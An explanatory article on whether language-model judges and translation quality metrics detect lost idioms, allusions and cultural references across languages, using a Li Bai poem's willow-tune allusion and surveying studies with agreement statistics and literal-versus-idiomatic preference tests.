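# How well language-model judges recognise idioms, allusions and cultural references across languages

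## What judges score and what an allusion asks them to notice

A language-model judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare texts in place of a human rater. Researchers use judges to grade translations, poems, summaries and answers, mainly because expert readers are slow and expensive, and developers increasingly use the grades to train other models. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes using these judges as the dominant way to evaluate many kinds of generated text, though mostly in English.

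Some of the things a good reader checks are easy to specify, such as whether a number is right or a verb is in the correct tense, but the rest depend on what the reader already knows. A set phrase or a half-quoted poem means little to someone who has never encountered it, and a translation can lose it entirely while staying smooth and grammatical. Do judges catch such losses, and do they catch them as often in low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train on, as in English? To interpret the evidence on either question, we need to know fairly exactly what a judge does when it produces a score.

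### How a score comes about

A language-model judge grades a translation by generating text, as it does for any other task. A program inserts the source sentence and a candidate translation into a fixed template, the model continues the text, and the program extracts a number from the continuation. Kocmi and Federmann (2023) introduced the best-known family of such templates, GEMBA, in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*. Their best-performing prompt asks for a score between 0 ("no meaning preserved") and 100 ("perfect meaning and grammar"). They tried it on seven GPT models, found the oldest, GPT-2, useless for grading, and sometimes got a remark instead of a number.

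Later papers have varied the GEMBA setup. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) adds an instruction to return only digits. In *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026) ran several judges twice, once with room for little more than the score and once with up to 16,384 tokens (word-pieces) to reason before scoring. But the descriptions of the two ends of the GEMBA scale have hardly changed, and they mention only meaning and grammar. The prompt doesn't specify whether a lost allusion counts as lost meaning.

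Other prompts have the judge choose the better of two translations or list errors. Error lists usually follow Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which raters mark each error by category and severity and a formula turns the marks into a score. MQM is better suited to errors like a wrong date than to a missed joke. In *Beyond Literal Mapping*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a single five-point scale instead of MQM to collect human ratings of slang, poetry and idiom-heavy prose. They reasoned that a misunderstood cultural reference tends to spoil the whole sentence and leaves no obvious span to mark.

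Developers make a quality-estimation metric by training a pretrained model, usually smaller than a judge, to predict a rating from the source and the translation alone. The training data are translations that people have already rated, mostly in the yearly campaigns of WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. CometKiwi and MetricX are the usual examples. The smallest CometKiwi has about 600 million parameters and the largest MetricX 13 billion. Such a metric takes no instructions, so users can't tell it to look for allusions, and its scoring criteria come only from past ratings. Tian and colleagues point out that the test datasets for such metrics come mostly from conventional sources such as news and Wikipedia, so a weakness on slang or poetry can go unnoticed. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) lists weak performance on unfamiliar domains and language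 pairs among the main limits of trained metrics. A judge could at least draw on everything in its training text, including anything about Tang poetry.

Both kinds of scorer can also receive a reference, a trusted human translation to compare with the candidate. A judge that doesn't know an idiom can then still detect that the reference doesn't mention fish. But a reference is only one person's translation. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) warned that references in a single style fail to reward different but equally accurate translations. This problem is worst for idioms and verse, where good translators differ most. References also contain mistakes. *REBEAL* (2026) tabulates how many WMT reference segments contain at least one error, and its title declares that human references are no longer the best translation. A judge may even ignore the reference and rely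 on what it learned in training, a failure that *Challenges and Recommendations* also records.

When developers train a translation model by reinforcement learning, they use the judge's score as the reward. The model being trained, called the generator, writes several candidate translations, and the judge scores each one. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more probable, so it does not discourage mistakes that the judge leaves unpenalised.

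### The willow tune

An idiom is a set phrase whose meaning does not follow from its words. Marmonier and colleagues give the example "I have other fish to fry", whose French equivalent is to have "other cats to whip" (*d'autres chats à fouetter*). A culture-specific item is a word or phrase whose meaning or function has no established equivalent in the target culture. *From Words to Worlds* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes *majiazi*, a Chinese log shelter, in its collection of 7,959 culturally loaded expressions. An allusion is an indirect reference to a text, story, custom or event that the writer expects the reader to know.

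The categories overlap. Han and colleagues list the Chinese saying about three cobblers under idioms and proverbs, but it is also an allusion, because in the full saying the cobblers together match Zhuge Liang, a famous third-century strategist.

A short poem by Li Bai, the eighth-century Tang poet, shows what a reader must notice to understand an allusion. The speaker hears a flute on a spring night in Luoyang. The third line is 此夜曲中聞折柳 ("this night, in the tune, [I] hear 'break willow'"). The last two characters are short for the title of an old melody, "Breaking the Willow". In the fourth line, the speaker asks who could hear it and not long for home.

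That melody is usually said to produce homesickness because of a custom. People seeing off a traveller broke a twig from a willow and gave it to them because, as Wang explains in *Lasting Sorrow*, the word for willow, *liu*, sounds like the word for "to stay". Some handbooks add that the giver bent the twig into a ring because "ring" is a homophone of "return". On this reading, the two characters of the tune title evoke a whole scene of parting.

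An English version titled *Spring Night in Lo-yang Hearing a Flute* has "Tonight if we should hear the willow-breaking song". An English reader may not know the custom, but can still tell that a particular song is playing and that its name involves breaking willows, and can look it up if curious. *Hearing A Flute On A Spring Night In Luoyang* has "In the middle of this nocturne I remember the snapped willow". This is fluent and even rather atmospheric, but it wrongly turns the song title into a tree that the speaker happens to recall, so the last line about home no longer follows from anything. Yet every content word of the Chinese has a counterpart in the English, so a grader who compares them word by word for meaning and grammar will find little to fault.

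The history of the parting custom complicates this example for anyone who writes answer keys. In *唐代の「折楊柳」*, a Japanese study of the willow tune in Tang poetry, Satō (2015) found no clear case of the custom in poems from before or during Li Bai's lifetime, only one doubtful line about a riding whip. The gift of a willow twig became a regular motif only from the middle of the dynasty onwards. In the earlier poems the tune makes soldiers on the frontier homesick, and in Li Bai's poem "Breaking the Willow" a woman breaks off a branch to send to someone far away. (Wang's example of the custom comes from Zhou Bangyan, who was born some three centuries after Li Bai died.) Another quatrain by Li Bai does connect willows with farewells, though nobody in it breaks a twig. In that poem, the spring wind knows the pain of parting and keeps the branches from turning green.

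If Satō is right, the textbook explanation reads a later custom back into the line. The word "farewell" may then be an anachronism in a third translation, *Hearing a Bamboo Flute on a Spring Night in Luoyang*, which spells out the allusion as "the farewell song of Willows Green". Translating the allusion as a snapped willow loses the tune under either account. But a test that marks a judge wrong for explaining the line by homesickness alone would then be measuring whether the judge knows the textbook explanation.

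### Four ways to miss it

Suppose a judge gives the snapped-willow version 92 out of 100. We can't tell from the score alone what went wrong, because there are at least four possible causes, each with a different remedy.

The model may not know the reference, meaning that it can't say what 折柳 refers to in this line when asked. If it replies about trees, it lacks the knowledge and could hardly have scored the line differently. Marmonier and colleagues think this explains much of why small judges do badly on idioms, since nobody can work out an idiom's meaning from its parts and a larger model can memorise more phrases. New slang, unlike a Tang poem, may also have appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, the point at which its training text ends. Tian and colleagues blame the cutoff for gaps in knowledge of slang and give their own judge a search tool to get around it.

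A model may also be able to explain a reference but fail to use it when scoring. It might name the tune and explain the homesickness when asked about the line, yet score the translation by comparing words. One way to test this is to add the explanation to the prompt and see what changes. Han and colleagues did something similar with a judge built on grok-4.1-fast, which receives a one-sentence explanation of each cultural expression. On translations by one system, its scores correlated with human judgments at 0.88. The correlation fell to 0.62 without the explanations, but only to 0.85 without the reference translations, so the explanations helped far more. I would not rely on the exact figures, because the explanation is close to an answer key for the human ratings, which recorded whether a translation expressed the cultural phrase correctly. The experiment also cannot distinguish missing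 knowledge from unused knowledge, since supplying a definition fixes both. Distinguishing them would also require asking the model directly what the phrase means.

A judge can also notice the loss and give it little weight. Its written comment says that the tune's title has disappeared, and it takes off three points. This is partly a dispute about taste, and two competent human readers might have it as well: for a subtitle the snapped willow may do, and for an anthology it will not. Designers can settle the weight in advance. Han and colleagues do so with a formula:

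score = valid × (α × fidelity + β × clarity)

"Valid" is 1 if the translation conveys the right cultural referent and 0 if not, and the weights α and β depend on the type of expression. If the validity check worked, the snapped willow would score zero however well it reads. A GEMBA prompt contains no such rule. Removing the validity check from Han and colleagues' judge lowered its correlation with human judgments from 0.88 to 0.76.

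Finally, the model may read the language poorly. It could have learned the association between willows and parting from English books and still misread a line of classical Chinese, for example by taking "hear" for "remember". This is perhaps the first thing to suspect in a language with very little training text. It can be tested by giving the judge plain sentences in that language with ordinary mistakes planted in them and seeing whether it finds the mistakes. *Challenges and Recommendations* notes, however, that linguistic and cultural competence may be independent of each other, so success on plain sentences is no evidence about allusions.

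Most published studies report how far a judge's scores agree with human ones, a figure that doesn't distinguish between the four. Any of them might cause low agreement, but if allusions are rare in the test set, agreement can be high even when all four are present.

### Reading the agreement figures

Meta-evaluation means testing a judge against human judgments or known answers, and a few statistics recur in it. Suppose an expert ranks four translations A, B, C and D from best to worst, and a judge scores them 85, 90, 70 and 60. The judge's ranking matches the expert's except that it puts B above A.

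Pairwise accuracy is the share of translation pairs that the judge orders as the expert does. Four translations make six pairs, so if the judge orders five of them as the expert does, its accuracy is 5/6, or 83 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

Kendall's τ (tau) is a rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings match. When no scores are tied, it is the number of pairs ordered the same way minus the number ordered differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Four scores form six pairs, so if five agree and one disagrees, τ is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A τ of 1 means the orderings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and random scores produce values near 0. Marmonier and colleagues use a variant that allows for ties, on sets of four translations ranging from fully idiomatic to fully literal. A negative value there indicates literality bias, a tendency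 to score word-for-word renderings above correct idiomatic ones. Spearman's ρ (rho), another rank correlation, is calculated from the differences in rank and is 0.80 for the same four scores. A ρ of 0.80 in one study and a τ of 0.67 in another may therefore describe identical behaviour.

If A and B differ only in the willow line, and the other pairs differ in grammar, the judge fails on the only pair where the allusion decides which text is better but still scores 83 per cent. An average over ordinary errors can almost completely hide a blind spot, a kind of error that a judge regularly fails to penalise.

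In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had three professional linguists annotate 300 English sentences, each with two Russian translations. One expert's preference matched those of the other two 75.3 per cent of the time. A GEMBA prompt that lists MQM errors, run on GPT-5.4, scored 58.7 per cent, and their best system, which merges the output of several models, scored 69.3 per cent. It is more informative to compare these scores with the human figure than with 100 per cent.

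Fleiss' κ (kappa) measures how much several raters who sort items into categories agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose three judges label four translations "good" or "bad". All three call the first good and the second bad. For each of the other two translations, two judges say good and one says bad.

For each item, take the share of rater pairs that agree. That is 1 for the first two items and 1/3 for the others, so the average is 0.667. For chance agreement, note that 7 of the 12 labels are "good" and 5 are "bad", which makes the chance that two random labels match (7/12)² + (5/12)² = 0.514. Then

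κ = (0.667 − 0.514) / (1 − 0.514) = 0.31

Chance alone would produce most of the two-thirds agreement. The resulting κ is close to the average of about 0.3 that *Challenges and Recommendations* quotes from a study of judges' consistency across 25 languages. κ measures whether judges agree with each other, or with themselves from one language to the next, so three judges who all admire the snapped willow agree perfectly whether or not they are right.

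### What languages the judges learned from

People often explain missed allusions by saying that judges learned mostly from English and Western text, but outsiders cannot properly check this for the most popular judges. Of the 33 multilingual judging studies in *Challenges and Recommendations*, 26 used a GPT model, and 10 of those used nothing else. OpenAI publishes little about its models' training data, and Kocmi and Federmann had already noted that information on GPT-4 was limited. The explanation fits Llama better. Llama appears in 13 of the studies, and Meta disclosed in 2024 that multilingual text made up about 8 per cent of the tokens in Llama 3's training mix. That figure is now old, and I know of no comparable breakdown for the leading models of late 2026.

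The premise fits Qwen less well. Seven of the surveyed studies used Qwen, whose developer, Alibaba, is Chinese. The makers of DeepSeek and Kimi are also Chinese, and *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, a study of translations from Pali, uses both models as judges alongside Qwen. Alibaba has said that Qwen 3's training text covers 119 languages and dialects, but that number doesn't show how much of the text is in each language.

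A developer's home country also doesn't predict much about how well its models judge. *TQLite* (2026) compared language models on a standard set of WMT translations and found the Qwen 3 models poor judges of translation, while Google's Gemma-3-27b equalled or beat GPT-4o. Marmonier and colleagues divided each judge's average score for literal translations of English idioms by its average for idiomatic ones, so a ratio under 1 means the judge preferred the idiomatic version. With Chinese as the target language, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 had a ratio of 0.72, and OLMo 3, an American model of the same size, had 0.73. With French, Qwen preferred the idiomatic version (0.92) and OLMo the literal one (1.07). With Greek, both preferred the literal version, OLMo much more strongly (1.60 against Qwen's 1.18). Marmonier and colleagues attribute OLMo's overall weakness to its far more limited multilingual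 training, which seems right for Greek and French but doesn't explain the Chinese result. They had only 15 Chinese base sentences, and all the idioms were English, so the comparison doesn't directly test whether judges recognise allusions such as the willow.

A model could learn the willow allusion without reading any Chinese, which is another reason not to infer its cultural knowledge from a language's share of its training data. Wang's account of the custom is in English, and English-language websites carry several translations of Li Bai's poem, some with notes. The model might not learn the allusion well from these sources, though. The notes to one English version, *Spring Night* (2021), explain the city's name and the poet's homesickness but don't mention the custom.

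## Direct tests of whether models recognise idioms and allusions

Of the four reasons a judge might miss an allusion, lack of knowledge is the easiest to test, because a researcher can ask the model what a phrase means. Few researchers designed such tests to study judges, but the tests cover the same model families that people use as judges.

### Naming the allusion

Allusions in classical Chinese are often very short, and Li Bai's readers were expected to recognise a tune from two characters. In *Efficiently Building a Domain-Specific Large Language Model from Scratch*, Li, Hu and Wang (2025) tested GPT-4 on such allusions against trained annotators and AI Taiyan, their own small model for classical Chinese. The detection task is to determine whether a text contains an allusion, and the identification task is to name it. For a line that mentions the poet Liu Zhen, for example, the correct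 name is "Liu Zhen's illness", a stock way of hinting that someone is bedridden and poor.

Li and colleagues scored identification by F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that the model gives):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a set of texts contains five allusions and a model names four but gets two wrong, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is 0.44.

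GPT-4 detected allusions with 73 per cent accuracy, but its F1 score for naming them was only 0.09. The annotators, who were graduate students and senior undergraduates in Chinese, scored 82 per cent and 0.78, and AI Taiyan scored 89 per cent and 0.76. These experiments date from March 2024, so the GPT-4 results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The gap between detection and naming is still instructive, because a model can often detect from a line's style that it contains an allusion without being able to identify the allusion.

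When Li and colleagues connected GPT-4 to a database of allusions, its F1 rose to 0.47. Some of that gain may have come from access to the allusions' names. If the scoring required the dataset's label, a model that correctly explained Liu Zhen's illness under another name would have received no credit. AI Taiyan, by contrast, had trained on about 200 million characters of allusion data. Even with the database, GPT-4 scored far below the annotators. The annotators' results were also modest given their training. Individually, they differed from the final answer key on almost a fifth of the detection questions, so a judge that disagrees with one expert about an allusion is not necessarily wrong.

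The format of the question matters as much as the subject. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Fùxì*, assembled 21 tasks on ancient Chinese, including a multiple-choice test on idioms and three tasks in which the model must name a source without any options. These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the models:

| Model | Idioms, multiple choice | Source of a poem line | Source of a famous quotation | Source of an idiom |
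|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.0 | 24.0 | 46.0 | 12.9 |
| Qwen-max | 85.9 | 58.0 | 75.0 | 41.3 |
| GLM-4-plus | 87.5 | 52.3 | 82.0 | 49.2 |
| InternLM 2.5 (20B) | 80.7 | 33.3 | 70.0 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 61.7 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.4 |

GPT-4o scores as well as two Chinese models, Qwen-max and GLM-4-plus, on multiple-choice questions. When asked to name the source of an idiom without options, it succeeds less than a third as often as either. These models are also old, but multiple-choice tests probably still miss such differences between newer models.

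How much this would reduce a judge's accuracy depends on the expression. People use idioms every day without knowing which book they come from, so a model might understand an idiom without being able to name its source. But an allusion such as Li Bai's willow tune often gets its meaning from its source.

Another Fùxì task scores models' explanations of idioms by their word overlap with a standard explanation. The 7-billion-parameter InternLM 2.5 scored 85.5 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 3.0, although GPT-4o did better on the multiple-choice test. The most likely reason is that InternLM had memorised the wording of the standard definitions. Word overlap rewards memorised wording and gives almost no credit to a correct explanation in other words.

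### Dough in the belly

In Darija, the Arabic dialect of Morocco, saying that a man has dough in his belly means he is hiding something. In *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija*, R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues (2026) collected 423 idioms, metaphors and proverbs like this one, along with 1,801 examples of figurative language in context. They asked 19 models and translation systems to translate them into English. Sixteen of the models also had to choose between a word-for-word translation and one that gives the intended meaning.

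When the expressions were presented on their own, 14 of the 16 models chose the intended meaning less than half the time. GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 61 per cent, compared with 45 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 39 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. There were two options, so models scoring below 50 per cent either chose the literal meaning more often than the intended one or sometimes gave no usable answer. When R'baiti and colleagues added six worked examples to the prompt, GPT-4.1 rose to 96 per cent and Sonnet to 97.

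Six examples can't have taught Sonnet hundreds of Darija expressions. They may have shown it what kind of answer the researchers wanted, in which case it already knew most of the expressions. But a model could also score close to 100 per cent without knowing any Darija by always picking the more natural English sentence, since "There is dough in his belly" looks like a word-for-word translation to anyone who reads English. The results for Fanar, an Arabic-centred model, fit this second explanation better. With the six examples, it chose correctly 89 per cent of the time in context, but its own translations of the same material averaged only 2.2 out of 5 for accuracy of meaning.

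(Opus scored 50 per cent with the examples, which is almost certainly an artefact. Seven much weaker models got 50.12 or 50.36 per cent on the same test, as they would by always answering with the same letter, and Opus's own translations of the isolated expressions were the best of all.)

Models can rely less on guessing when they have to write a translation. R'baiti and colleagues checked 100 of GPT-4.1's translations by hand and found 57 correct and 43 too literal. For instance, it translated a proverb about trying to hide the obvious literally, as covering the sun with a sieve. The collection may somewhat overstate the models' ability, because R'baiti and colleagues gathered some of the expressions by asking GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash for them, so expressions that no model knows were less likely to be included.

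The same study tested Gemini 3.8 Flash as a judge. Gemini and three Moroccan raters scored 380 translations, and Gemini's scores correlated with the raters' average at a Spearman's ρ of 0.82. Gemini was given the correct English translation, so it could have scored well with little knowledge of Darija, and the high correlation doesn't show whether it would recognise the idiom "dough in the belly" without that translation. The translations also ranged from GPT-4.1's to those of a tiny model that mostly produced unrelated text, and almost any competent judge can tell those apart.

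### Ratings from native speakers

Translation failures are useful but indirect evidence about judges, because a model that can't translate a pun may well not notice when another model translates one badly. In the pilot study *Be My Cheese?*, Van Doren and Holland (2025) had 22 people assess three models' translations of English marketing emails into 20 languages. One email contained the Valentine's pun "Will you brie mine?", which two of the models translated into Italian as a request to be the sender's cheese. In the German translations, "cat's meow", an old American phrase for something excellent, became *Katzenjammer*, a word whose sad associations make it unsuitable for an advertisement.

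The full benchmark, by Van Doren, Ford and colleagues (2026), also called *Be My Cheese?*, covers seven models and 15 languages. Five native speakers of each language scored 25 marked phrases per model from 0 to 3. Holidays averaged 2.20 and cultural concepts such as "zero-waste" averaged 2.19, but idioms averaged 1.65 and puns 1.45. The idiom average overstates performance because it excludes idioms the models left in English, which they did more often than with any other category.

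The set has only four idioms and four puns, so the exact averages depend a good deal on which ones Van Doren and colleagues chose. The five raters also didn't agree closely. Krippendorff's α, an agreement measure that, like κ, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.45 overall and 0.31 for puns. No judge could closely match all five raters when they differ that much about whether a joke has survived.

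The weakest model, Aya Expanse 8B, averaged 0.16 for whole emails in Swahili and 0.15 in Urdu, as one would expect if languages with less training text fare worse. Mandarin shows the risk of reading too much into results for one language. It came second from last in the pilot, with only three evaluations, and Van Doren and Holland suggested that the writing system partly explained this. In the larger study, which used Taiwanese Mandarin, it received significantly higher ratings than Spanish, Swahili and Urdu.

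### Knowing an expression and using it

Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested knowledge and translation on the same sentences in *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*. They used 1,470 sentences, each containing at least one culture-specific item, from novels such as *Don Quixote*, *Anna Karenina* and Yu Hua's *To Live*. The sentences covered 12 translation directions among English, Spanish, Japanese, Chinese and Russian. GPT-5-nano scored every translation from 1 to 7 on five criteria. Two of them concern the items directly: contextual accuracy (whether the translation conveys what the author meant by the item) and cultural adaptation (whether it works for readers in the target culture).

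The easy and hard categories resembled those in *Be My Cheese?*, although one study relied on people and the other on a model judge. Geographical and ecological items averaged 5.03 for contextual accuracy. Idioms, allusions, proverbs, slang and wordplay, which Yuan and colleagues group as "language symbols", averaged 4.39, the lowest of the five categories.

To test what the models knew, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o write a question for each item with four possible translations, three of them clearly wrong. All seven models they tested translated better on sentences for which they had answered every question correctly. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 5.11 for contextual accuracy on those sentences and 4.52 on the rest, while a small Llama 3 scored 4.01 and 3.23. Part of this difference may arise because some sentences are easier both to answer questions about and to translate.

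Yuan and colleagues use the term "knowledge-application gap" for cases where a model chooses the right meaning but then translates the sentence badly. One sentence from their Chinese material says that women all have one 心眼 and that nobody can change a woman's mind once she has made it up. The two characters literally mean "heart" and "eye", but here they suggest stubbornness. The model picked "stubbornness" from four options, which included "eyes in one's heart", but its own translation began "Women are all heart-eyed".

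The model could have found "stubbornness" by elimination, because the rest of the sentence practically defines the word. It may never have known the meaning in a form it could use while translating. If so, part of the gap comes from a test that is too easy to pass.

A model might also know the meaning but keep to the source wording out of habit. Yuan and colleagues found that most models' default translations were closer to those they produced when told to stay near the source than to those they produced when told to adapt it for the reader. But telling models to adapt hardly changed their scores for cultural adaptation. GPT-4o's score rose from 5.17 to 5.19, and DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 5.30 to 5.20. Habit alone therefore doesn't explain much.

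A third possibility is that models use what they know only some of the time. Yuan and colleagues took sentences that five strong models had translated poorly and collected three attempts at each. Only 19 to 35 per cent of the failures in cultural adaptation scored 3 or lower on all three attempts, compared with 42 to 51 per cent for contextual accuracy. The failures that did not persist are at least as informative as the persistent ones, which Yuan and colleagues emphasise, because they show the model producing a better translation on another attempt. Some of these apparent improvements could be noise in the judge's scores, though. When GPT-5-nano scored a sample of translations a second time, its new scores for cultural adaptation correlated with the old ones at a Kendall's τ of only 0.62.

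A two-stage prompting method that drew on the model's knowledge of the item narrowed the gap for some models. On sentences where the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 knew the item, its contextual accuracy was 5.21 with this method and 4.89 with ordinary prompting. The small Llama 3 stayed at 4.01.

A judge could have the same trouble as a translator. It might pick "stubbornness" in a quiz and then accept "heart-eyed" when scoring. Yuan and colleagues didn't test GPT-5-nano in this way, but they did compare its scores with those of two professional bilingual annotators for each translation direction, both with and without a reference translation in the prompt:

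| Criterion | Between the two annotators (τ) | Judge with reference (τ) | Judge without reference (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual accuracy | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Cultural adaptation | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

Yuan and colleagues found that giving the judge a reference brought its scores closer to human ones on all five criteria. For cultural adaptation, however, the reference raised τ by only 0.03, and the judge without one was already fairly close to the level at which the annotators agreed with each other. These results don't fully support the paper's claim that references are indispensable for bringing automatic scores into line with human ones. The comparison with the annotators also slightly favours the judge, because translations on which the annotators differed by more than two points were left out when measuring the judge but kept when measuring the annotators.

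References may have helped so little because the prompts for contextual accuracy and cultural adaptation already list the culture-specific items in the sentence and limit the judge to assessing those. GPT-5-nano therefore didn't have to work out that 心眼 needed assessing.

### Being told where to look

Nearly every test described so far gives the model a hint about what to look for. A question about 心眼 makes it clear that 心眼 matters, and even the detection task in classical Chinese makes it clear that there may be an allusion to find. An ordinary GEMBA prompt gives no such hint, so a model that finds the willow tune when told to search for allusions could still overlook it when grading.

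Recent models can find allusions well when they search for them. Wang, Si and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, gave twelve models every chapter of the *Book of Han*, a first-century history, and every book of the *Analects*, the sayings of Confucius, and told them to find each place where the history reuses the sayings. Three experts examined the 3,489 distinct candidates the models proposed and accepted 2,533. About a quarter of the accepted pairs share no run of three characters. In one, an imperial edict mentions how Confucius answered a duke without repeating any character of the saying.

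The models varied widely, however. The share of valid proposals ranged from 56 to 93 per cent across the twelve models, and 68 per cent of the candidates were each proposed by only one model. The 68 per cent figure overstates the disagreement, since Wang and colleagues counted two proposals as different if their boundaries differed by a single character. Still, each model evidently misses many echoes that another will find. Nobody knows how many all twelve missed, because the experts only saw what at least one model had proposed.

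Models can miss many allusions even in English. Cameron (2026), in *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'*, used several models to search Cormac McCarthy's novels for biblical allusions. The system recovered 62 of the 115 that scholars had already documented, or 54 per cent. It recovered 75 per cent of direct quotations but 30 per cent of biblical images that McCarthy had reworked. The models were searching specifically for allusions to the Bible, which is about as well documented as a source can be. Cameron attributes the misses mainly to the stages that match rare words mechanically. However, Claude Sonnet also read every passage for biblical language, and Gemini 3.1 Pro read whole novels alongside the Bible, and neither found the missing 53 allusions.

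A judge grading a translation usually gets no such instruction. To measure what it recognises unprompted, researchers have to avoid mentioning the allusion, as one test with famous film quotations does. Web search alone would not solve the problem, because a judge has to identify that the willow might be an allusion before looking it up.

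## Paired tests: literal against idiomatic translations

Researchers can test whether a judge notices idioms unprompted by having it score two translations of the same sentence that differ only in how they render an idiom. One translates the idiom word for word, and the other conveys its meaning. The researchers ask for an ordinary quality score without mentioning idioms, so any gap between the scores should come from how the judge treats the phrase.

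### "I only understood train station"

*ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022), a collection of 36,476 test cases for translation metrics, includes idiom pairs. One German source sentence ends *ich verstand nur Bahnhof*, literally "I only understood train station". The good English translation uses "it was all Greek to me", and the incorrect one translates the idiom literally. To build the pairs, Amrhein and colleagues chose 102 English sentences with idioms that have a differently worded equivalent in German, and translated them into German.

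Each case also has a reference translation that words the idiom differently from the good translation. If the reference uses an idiom, the good translation is a plain paraphrase such as "I did not understand them", and vice versa. A metric therefore can't pick the good translation just by matching words against the reference.

A related set of errors shows why this precaution matters. A machine translated "dragon flies" word for word into German as *Drachenfliegen*, which is not what Germans call the insect. Amrhein and colleagues corrected such errors once with the reference's own word (*Libellen*) and once with a synonym (*Wasserjungfern*). Metrics that use a reference scored 0.32 lower on average with the synonym, while reference-free metrics scored 0.12 higher.

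These scores are a form of Kendall's τ that counts ties as failures. If a metric scores the good version higher in 70 of 100 pairs, the incorrect one higher in 20, and both equally in 10, its τ is (70 − 30)/100 = 0.40. A metric that scores both versions equally in every pair gets −1, the same as one that always scores the incorrect version higher.

Amrhein and colleagues published no separate score for the idioms. They grouped the idioms into a set of 10,489 mistranslations, on which 24 metrics averaged 0.33, so that average is almost no evidence of how well the metrics handle idioms. In a follow-up, also called *ACES*, Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2023) tested newer metrics on the same collection, including a GEMBA prompt for GPT-4, and again found that no metric was clearly best.

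### The preference ratio

Marmonier and colleagues published a much fuller test in October 2026. They wrote 163 triplets, each consisting of an English sentence with an idiom, a literal translation and an idiomatic one. Spanish has 38 triplets, French has 20, and Arabic, Chinese, Greek, Italian, Japanese, Russian and Turkish have 15 each. They accepted an English idiom only if the target language had a readily identifiable equivalent that differed from the literal translation. For example, the literal Spanish version of "I started to smell a rat" is *empecé a oler una rata*, while the idiomatic version refers to a smell of singeing (*chamusquina*).

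The sentences were then combined at random into segments of two to five sentences, with 1,200 segments per language. This brought the total to 10,963 test items but added no new idioms. For seven of the languages, all the items come from just 15 sentences, and recombining them can't show what the results would have been with a different 15.

Marmonier and colleagues call the ratio quoted earlier for Qwen and OLMo the preference ratio. It is the average score of literal translations divided by that of idiomatic ones, and a value above 1 indicates literality bias. They invert the ratio for MetricX, which counts errors, so lower scores are better.

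Suppose a judge gives scores out of 100 to a literal and an idiomatic French translation of each of three English expressions. For "once in a blue moon", the literal translation gets 90 and *tous les 36 du mois* ("every 36th of the month") gets 75. For "when pigs fly", the literal translation gets 80 and *quand les poules auront des dents* ("when hens have teeth") gets 75. For "Sick, my foot!", the literal translation gets 40 and the version with *mon œil* ("my eye") gets 90. The literal translations average 70 and the idiomatic ones 80, a ratio of 0.875. The judge therefore appears to score idiomatic translations higher, although it gave the literal version the higher score in two of the three pairs.

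Ratios are also hard to compare between MetricX and the judges. If a judge gives a literal translation 90 and an idiomatic one 95, the ratio is 0.95. The same opinion expressed as 10 and 5 error points gives a ratio of 0.50. Marmonier and colleagues treat the direction of a preference as more informative than its size.

### Which systems prefer the literal version

Marmonier and colleagues tested eleven quality-estimation metrics and ten language models as judges, none of which received a reference. These are the ratios for five of the systems, with the three judges in reasoning mode:

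| Target language | CometKiwi (2022) | MetricX-24 (13B) | OLMo 3 (32B) | Qwen 3 (32B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 1.449 | 0.509 | 1.603 | 1.180 | 0.493 |
| Arabic | 1.230 | 0.635 | 1.319 | 1.038 | 0.413 |
| Italian | 1.424 | 0.767 | 1.300 | 0.937 | 0.429 |
| French | 1.221 | 0.759 | 1.072 | 0.916 | 0.465 |
| Russian | 1.232 | 0.424 | 1.030 | 0.927 | 0.375 |
| Turkish | 1.087 | 0.531 | 1.013 | about 1 | 0.277 |
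| Japanese | 1.084 | 0.734 | 1.134 | 0.839 | 0.277 |
| Spanish | 1.093 | 0.496 | 0.985 | 0.898 | 0.407 |
| Chinese | 1.065 | 0.374 | 0.727 | 0.719 | 0.281 |

CometKiwi from 2022 and the two smaller versions of MetricX from 2023 score the literal version higher than the idiomatic one in all nine languages. The largest MetricX from 2023 does so in every language except Chinese. The small language models also do badly. The smallest Qwen, with 0.6 billion parameters, gives the two versions nearly identical scores, and without reasoning it sometimes gives every version of a segment exactly the same score. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen distinguishes them, but in Greek its average score for literal translations is 2.3 times its average for idiomatic ones. Only Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters and the two larger versions of MetricX-24, a metric that developers also use as a reward, score the idiomatic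 version higher in every language.

The graded series tests whether a system can also rank mixtures of literal and idiomatic translation. Marmonier and colleagues took the three-sentence segments and translated none, one, two or all three sentences literally. One segment translated into Italian contains "born with a silver spoon in his mouth", "once in a blue moon" and "under the weather". In the fully idiomatic version, the man was born wearing a shirt, the speaker sees his brother whenever a pope dies, and the speaker is feeling a bit low. The other versions replace these phrases with literal translations of the English, one at a time. A perfect judge's scores fall with each replacement, which gives a Kendall's τ of 1.

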